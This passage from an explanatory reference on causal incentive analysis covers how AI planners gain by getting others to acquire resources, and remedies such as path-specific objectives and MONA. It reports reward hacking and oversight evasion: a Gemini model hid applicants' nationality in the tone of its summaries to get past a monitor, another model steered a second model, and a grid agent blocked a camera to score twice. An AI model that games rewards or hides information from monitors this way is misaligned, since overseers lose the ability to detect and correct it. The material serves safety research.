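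Records do help distinguish versions A and B, because contractors in those versions vary more. In version A, urged contractors that rent servers succeed more often than those that don't, while in version B both groups succeed equally often. But a higher success rate like the one in version A could have another explanation. In another variant, made up for this reference, the contractors that rent servers also assign an experienced engineer to the job, and only the engineer affects success.

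| | Version A | Version B | Engineer variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, urged contractors that rent | 90% | 84% | 90% |
| Success rate, urged contractors that don't rent | 60% | 84% | 60% |
| Success rate after a plain message | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| The same, if the operator supplies every contractor with servers | 90% | 63% | 63% |
| ICI on the servers | yes | no | no |

Version A and the engineer variant produce identical records, even if the operator chooses messages at random. In the engineer variant, the planner has an instrumental control incentive on the engineer's assignment but none on the servers. To tell the versions apart, the operator has to intervene on the servers.

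*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) proves a related result about designing incentives for people. In its example, a company screens job applicants by their open-source contributions, and applicants respond by contributing more. The screening rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but gaming if contributions only reflect existing skill.

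They show that anyone who could always find a rule that encourages improvement, or establish that none exists, could also work out the direction of every arrow in a causal graph whose links are already known. For each link, they treat one variable as the quality to improve and let people change only the other. If some rule leads to improvement, the arrow points towards the quality; otherwise it points the other way. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise the average of its effect. Observational data do not generally reveal the direction of arrows, so such data are not enough for designing these rules either. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that the problem is more tractable when the designer can try out rules and observe how people respond.

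The theorem concerns incentives that a decision rule creates for others, not an AI system's own incentives. Everitt, Fox and colleagues argue in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that one cannot infer most types of incentive without a causal model, but they leave extending Miller and colleagues' result to other types for future work. The appendix example already shows that observational data can be insufficient for inferring ICIs.

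### Documents and experiments

Some arrows follow from the system's design. A developer knows what the planner observes and how training scores it, which Everitt and colleagues say makes the causal structure somewhat easier to find. For example, if training scores each message before the contractor has rented anything, the score cannot depend on the rental. But the developer's documents won't show how contractors respond to messages or what else they might do with the servers.

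The operator can investigate the remaining arrows by experiment. Sending messages at random tests whether urging affects rentals, and supplying servers at random tests whether servers affect success. At the conventional 5% significance and 80% power, detecting a difference between success rates of 90% and 60% would take about 32 contractors with supplied servers and 32 without. Detecting a difference between 61% and 60% would take about 37,500 in each group. An experiment can therefore show that an effect is probably small, but it cannot prove that an arrow is absent.

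### Discovering the agents by experiment

Kenton and colleagues offer a procedure for finding the whole diagram, including which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

The procedure works on the mechanised graph and has three steps:

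1. **Find the arrows.** The experimenter holds all variables but two fixed, changes one of the two and checks whether the other responds. This covers the rules behind the nodes as well as the nodes themselves.
2. **Find what matters for its own sake.** When one node's rule responds to a change in another node's rule, the experimenter cuts the second node off from everything it affects and checks whether the response persists. The response must also disappear when the first node has no effects of its own.
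3. **Label the nodes.** If a response passes both checks, the node that responds is a decision and the node it responds to is a utility. Decisions and utilities linked in this way belong to the same agent.

In version A, a planner that learns that contractors have begun to ignore messages switches from urging to a plain message, so its policy responds to the contractors' renting rule. If the experimenter then makes the servers useless for the task, a planner that wants only success sends the plain message whatever the renting rule, so the servers are not one of its utility nodes. A planner that has come to value the contractor's servers enough for their own sake would still urge the contractors that respond, but not the others. The procedure would then label the servers as a utility node, although the designers' diagram would not.

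Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from those of other agents.
- Agents respond optimally to every change, in every situation they might face.
- When several policies are equally good, an agent always chooses between them in the same order.
- Only decision rules adapt for the sake of their consequences.
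- The experimenter can replace the rule behind any node with any deterministic function, and the agents can adapt to the change.

Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds decisions whose consequences are in the model and matter enough to the agent, but it may also mislabel other nodes as decisions.

These experiments would be hard to run with real contractors, since an operator can't rewrite how contractors make decisions. Kenton and colleagues see more promise in settings where experiments are easier to run, such as software simulations. Even there, the simplest version of the first step takes many experiments. Version A has four nodes and four rules behind them. If each of these eight had only two possible values, the experimenter would need 8 × 2⁷ = 1,024 conditions. More efficient methods exist, but they usually require additional assumptions.

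A trained system may also fail to adapt because its policy no longer changes. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as part of the agent in such cases. An experimenter would have to retrain the planner for each change, unless the planner can adapt to a description of the change in its prompt.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the procedure for giving different answers about essentially the same model. In one example, the procedure finds an agent only if the modeller represents the rules as separate variables. The paper also describes the procedure as theoretical rather than practical.

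### Recovering the agent's own model

An analyst could instead try to recover the causal model that the planner has learned. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, show that this is possible in principle for some tasks. If an agent chooses well under a large enough range of changes to its environment, an observer can reconstruct the environment's causal model from the agent's choices.

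An example shows how choices can reveal a probability. Suppose a system earns 1 for correctly predicting whether a contractor that has received a plain message will end up with servers. The contractor rents them with probability 0.1. The operator will supply servers itself with probability p, and tells the system so. The system should predict "servers" once p + 0.1(1 − p) exceeds 0.5, which happens when p is above 4/9, or about 0.44. An observer who sees the prediction switch at that value can calculate the contractor's probability of 0.1. Richens and Everitt's proof uses the same idea, combining interventions in different proportions to find where the best decision changes.

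For an optimal agent, their method recovers the graph and probabilities of everything that affects utility, except in finely tuned cases, such as when a variable changes how much utility varies but not its average. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the method may miss weak arrows. So an analyst who finds no path in such a graph cannot conclude that the agent gains nothing through the servers. They also show the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find nearly optimal policies when the environment changes.

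However, the theorem covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't influence utility through the environment, such as making a prediction. An ICI on a contractor's servers requires that kind of influence, so the theorem doesn't apply to the planner in version A. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up called *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. "Mediation" here means influence through the environment, so this extension would bring the result much closer to the planner's situation. *General agents contain world models* (2025) and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) study similar questions for general-purpose agents and for robust decisions under uncertainty.

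These results make it more reasonable to expect a capable planner to have a model of how contractors respond, but the analyst still has to extract that model. Doing so by observing the planner's choices under a wide range of changes could take as many experiments as studying the contractors directly. If the planner copes only with familiar kinds of contractor, its model of the others may also be poor.

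Asking the planner whether the contractor's servers help with the task may not work either. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no feedback-based training method that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent may learn to give answers that its evaluators would judge to be true, which can differ from its beliefs about things they cannot observe. If the operator can't check whether the servers help, the planner may answer in this way.

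### No measured error rates

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of ICIs as a detector of indirect resource acquisition, so there are no figures for how often the method misses real cases or raises false alarms. In April 2025, the publication list of the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose members developed many of these methods, included no paper described as such a test.

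The proofs assume a correct diagram, so they cannot show how often analysts draw one. The experiments on intention and workplace shortcuts described earlier tested agents' behaviour, but not whether a diagram drawn beforehand would predict which agents gain by getting someone else to acquire resources.

Such a test could use simulated markets. Developers would train some planners in markets like version A and others in markets like version B, and give analysts only the design documents and past records. The analysts would draw diagrams and predict which planners gain through the contractors' servers. The developers could then compare these predictions with the known answers, and check whether each planner changes its messages when servers become useless. Even if the analysts identified the incentive in 59 out of 59 independent cases where it was present, the result would show with 95% confidence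 only that they miss fewer than about one in twenty such cases, and only in markets like the simulated ones.

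## Can the incentive be removed by changing the objective?

An operator who finds that a planner benefits from influencing a contractor's servers can try to remove that benefit. The published remedy is to reward the planner as if its influence through a chosen variable had not occurred. The planner can still affect the variable, but doing so no longer improves its score.

### Scoring a recommender on the original user

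Everitt and colleagues propose changing the objective of their content recommender, which might get more clicks by changing users' opinions. In the redesigned system, the recommender's reward is the number of clicks that a separately trained model of the user's original preferences predicts for each post. The recommender still has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the predicted clicks, and so an incentive to show posts the user would like, but it no longer has an ICI on the user's later opinions.

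A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a critique of this design, gives the example of a recommender that offers a user up to five links in turn. The user leaves after declining one. The user clicks a link to a cat post with probability 0.5 and a link to a panda post with probability 0.4, but anyone who reads one panda post will click every later panda link. Five panda links therefore get 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat links get about 0.97. The redesigned recommender predicts clicks from the user's original preferences, which gives only about 0.66 for the panda links, so it offers cats.

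This works only if the prediction model leaves out the influence it is supposed to exclude. If developers train it on data from people who have already read several posts, it will learn that panda links do well late in a sequence, and the reward for changing opinions will return. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered by itself. The same commenter points out that learning from one post per user would leave much less training data and could make the recommendations much worse.

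### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this idea into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The designer first marks part of the environment as *delicate*, meaning that a good reward for it is hard to specify and that deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Examples might include a person's political beliefs or the price of an asset, which the law may forbid anyone to manipulate.

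The designer then picks a default action and scores every other action by comparison with it, counting only effects that do not pass through the delicate variable. If Z is that variable, a the action and ā the default, the score is

U(a, Z(ā)).

This nested counterfactual is the utility of taking action a while Z takes the value it would have had after the default action ā. Strictly, the objective also subtracts the utility of the default action, but this is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the agent acts repeatedly, the designer also has to assume a policy for its later actions and remove any indirect routes by which its actions affect Z.

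The paper proves that the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate variable in the modified graph, because no directed path leads from the action to that variable. The agent trains as if the modified graph described its environment, but in the real environment its actions still affect the variable.

To compute the score, the designer needs an estimate of Z(ā). The paper suggests three ways to get one, which for the contractor's servers would be:

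- **Policy baseline:** simulate how many servers the contractor would have if the planner followed a trusted policy, such as always sending the plain message.
- **State baseline:** use a rule for how such contractors' holdings usually change.
- **Fixed state:** assume the contractor keeps the servers it has now.

The paper presents the first method as the most principled, but it requires a good simulation. Whichever method the designer uses, the estimate must not depend on the action the agent is considering.

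### The planner under the new score

For the planner, the path to exclude runs from the message through the servers to success. With the plain message as the default, the scores are:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for urging | 0.63 − 0.05 = 0.58 | 0.84 − 0.05 = 0.79 |
| Score for a plain message | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Message the planner sends | plain | urging |
| Expected number of servers | 1 | 8 |
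| Actual probability of success | 0.63 | 0.84 |

In version A, the planner stops urging. Urging scores 0.58, the same figure the ICI test produced earlier, so the remedy amounts to training the planner on the quantity used to detect the incentive. This change lowers the probability of success from 0.84 to 0.63.

In version B, the planner keeps urging because this makes the contractor work more carefully, which the new score still counts. The contractor still ends up with seven more servers on average than after a plain message, even with the incentive removed.

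Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They give no general way to prove that a variable is stable.

### Two simulations

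The paper's first experiment resembles version A. An agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent must first push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent whose score is calculated as if the person were still on the path gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long path and earns 1. Subtracting 11 for pushing, a penalty that neither agent trained on, leaves the ordinary agent with −1 and the other with 1.

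The second agent does take the short path if the person is already in the river for some other reason. When 10% of its actions were random, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. Its average score, including the penalty, was 0.9. A planner trained this way would also use any servers a contractor happened to have, including those it had accidentally caused the contractor to rent.

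The second experiment shows the problem in version B. A population of small neural networks recommended ten types of article to ten types of user. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who got good recommendations visited more often. At regular intervals, copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst. For this step, the researchers scored the networks as if users' preferences had followed a baseline.

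Over 100 runs, all three kinds of baseline slowed the change in users' preferences. They reduced recommendation accuracy only slightly and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted, as they did even with completely random recommendations. Accurate recommendations made them drift faster, because an accurate network shows users the same topics more often.

### Limiting the gain itself

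The operator needs a separate penalty or constraint to limit the contractor's total gain in version B. One option is to subtract a fixed amount from the planner's utility for each server the contractor rents. Urging raises the planner's utility by 0.16 and adds seven servers on average, so a penalty above 0.16/7, or about 0.023 per server, would stop the urging.

However, this penalty creates a new path from the message through the servers to the planner's utility. The planner now gains when contractors rent fewer servers. It might discourage them from renting servers they need for other customers, or persuade them to rent under another company's name.

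The operator could instead penalise the message by subtracting a further 0.17 for urging, whatever the contractor then does. This reduces the value of urging in version B to 0.62, just below the 0.63 for a plain message. The penalty creates no incentive to control the servers. But the operator has to know in advance which messages lead contractors to rent, and the planner may find a wording that has the same effect without the penalty.

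### Getting the baseline wrong

In version A, an error in the baseline does not change the planner's choice if the error is the same for both messages. If the operator thinks that 30% of contractors would rent after a plain message, when the true figure is 10%, both scores rise by 0.06 and the planner still chooses the plain message.

The error matters if the value of the servers depends on the message. In the earlier variant where contractors leave their servers idle unless urged, a plain message scores 0.60 and urging scores 0.55 + 0.3q, where q is the estimated chance of a rental after a plain message. If q is 0.1, the true value, urging scores 0.58 and the planner sends the plain message. If q is 0.3, urging scores 0.64, so the planner urges and contractors rent eight servers on average.

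A worse mistake is to estimate the rental separately for each message. An operator who used past records to enter 0.8 for urged contractors and 0.1 for the others would restore the original objective, under which urging scores 0.79 and a plain message scores 0.63. The same leak occurs when a click model's estimates include the recommender's influence.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that their method needs path-specific effects, which experiments cannot identify beyond a single time step. A simulation can supply these effects, but they are only as accurate as the simulation.

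Even a correctly measured baseline may be a bad one. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show that rewarding a system according to a person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in. In their example, Bob may start out as a conspiracy theorist who wants conspiracy content but would lose interest if the system stopped showing it. A system rewarded according to his initial preferences keeps showing it, so he remains a conspiracy theorist. The paper compares eight objectives for people whose preferences change and finds that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only optimal behaviour.

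### When another variable stands in for the excluded one

Armstrong and Gorman themselves object that an agent may keep manipulating a variable even after designers remove it from the score. They imagine a mobile game with a matchmaker that chooses opponents for new players. A player who loses to someone with an expensive mace may overrate the mace and buy one. To prevent this, the designers score the matchmaker on the purchases they would predict if the player's ranking of the weapons hadn't changed.

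But the player also learns to use a mace from the match. The player's ranking and skill always change together in the data, so a prediction model can attribute the purchase to either, and the data can't show which is right. If the model attributes it to skill, which the score does not hold fixed, the matchmaker will choose opponents with maces exactly as before.

The same can happen in the earlier case where we cannot tell from the records whether the servers or the message caused success. Suppose we hold the servers at zero, as they would be after a plain message. Urging then scores −0.05 under a model in which the servers cause success, so the planner stops urging, but 0.95 under a model in which the message causes success directly, so the planner continues.

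In a reply to the post, the recommender's designers agreed that an agent without a control incentive may still influence the variable as a side effect, and said they had added "instrumental" to the term to make this distinction clear. The critics answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave "as if it was specifically manipulating" the variable. The critics seem right to me about agents that rely on a learned prediction model. The proof that the incentive is gone assumes that the score holds the correct variable fixed, which is false if the model uses a stand-in for that variable.

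### Legitimate requests and neglected resources

Sometimes an agent's job is to influence another party. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested path-specific objectives in two small games where one player can mislead another. In the first, a player who may be weak or strong decides whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent then decides whether to attack. Removing the path through the opponent's decision made the player honest, because it still preferred to retreat when weak and defend when strong. In the second game, the player could earn a reward only by telling the other player what to bet on. Removing the path through the other player's bet made every policy score the same, so the player learned nothing.

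A planner whose job is to order servers from a supplier would be in the same position, since it would bear the cost of each order and get no credit for the servers. Choosing the plain message as the default doesn't fully solve this. Suppose that in version A sending a plain message lowers the score by 0.01, silence doesn't change it, and no contractor rents without receiving a message. If the rental is held as it would be after a plain message, silence scores 0.63 and the plain message 0.62. The planner stays silent because the score for silence already includes the servers that the message would have brought. But silence actually yields 0.60, while sending the message yields 0.62.

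Sahbane and colleagues propose *shielding* as an alternative. The agent starts with a policy known to be honest and adopts a higher-scoring one only if a check finds no deception in any possible situation. With shielding, the player learned the best honest policy in both games. An operator could use a similar check to allow ordinary orders and block pressure or false claims, but would first have to define those terms. Sahbane and colleagues warn that checking every situation may be infeasible in larger problems.

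An agent with no reason to change a variable also has no reason to protect it. In another example made for this reference, a contractor already has ten servers, and the planner chooses how to run a task on them. A careful method succeeds with probability 0.9. A shortcut saves 0.02 but disables the servers, which lowers the probability of success to 0.6. Under the ordinary objective, the careful method scores 0.90 and the shortcut 0.62, so the planner chooses the careful method. If the objective instead scores each method as if the servers were in the state the careful method leaves them in, the shortcut scores 0.92, so the planner chooses it and disables the servers.

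The remedy can also miss gains that arise because other parties anticipate what the agent will do. In the award example, the contractors buy equipment before the planner chooses, so holding the equipment fixed changes none of the planner's scores. The planner still favours equipped contractors, and both still buy. The operator could instead apply the method to the planner's award rule, holding the equipment as it would be if the planner drew lots. Neither contractor would have equipment in that case, so every rule would score 6. The planner would then have no reason to prefer or avoid a rule that makes contractors buy, so it could still adopt one.

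### Trials with language models

As of October 2026, no published trial appears to have scored a language-model agent as if another party had not gained resources. The closest evidence comes from MONA, a training method that replaces later rewards with an overseer's approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe the redesigned recommender as a special case of MONA.

In one of their experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model reviewed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. It then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

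With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and the same change made no difference to it.

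A variant of this experiment is more relevant to steering others. The researchers had a second, frozen model make the loan decision and used that decision as the approval for the first model's summary. The first model learned to convey the nationality through the summary's tone, which led the second model to use it. Training each step separately had removed the first model's reason to coordinate with its own later decisions, but the approval still rewarded it for influencing the other model. A planner trained on approval that depends on the contractor's actions would have the same reason to urge the contractor on.

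Approval given before the contractor reacts avoids this, but the result then depends on the overseer. The planner learns not to press contractors if the overseer disapproves of it, but learns to urge them if the overseer wants the task to succeed and correctly predicts that urging will help. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer, and it can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues do not recommend this method for current systems.

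*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced perfect approval with approval learned from data, in a small grid game where an agent can cheat by blocking a camera and then scoring twice. In the original published results, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. With learned approval, Heath's best agent also never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath attributes the result to too little learning. An agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to cheat either, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

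*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) suggests that describing a new objective in a language model's prompt, without retraining the model, may do little to change its behaviour. In four of the paper's test environments, restating or re-weighting an objective that the model already had made little difference. The paper concludes that developers need to change the reward signal or the structure of the task. It did not test an instruction to ignore gains made through someone else, which might work better.

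Changing the task can be effective. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues put most of the incentives in their workplace benchmark into documents, deadlines and blocked procedures rather than the prompt, and agents almost never took a permitted shortcut that didn't help with the task. In version A, the operator could supply enough servers of its own for every task, so the planner would have no use for the contractor's. Tasks would then succeed with probability 0.9 after either message. A plain message would yield 0.90 and urging 0.85, so the planner would have no reason to urge. The operator also would not have to estimate what the contractor would otherwise have done.
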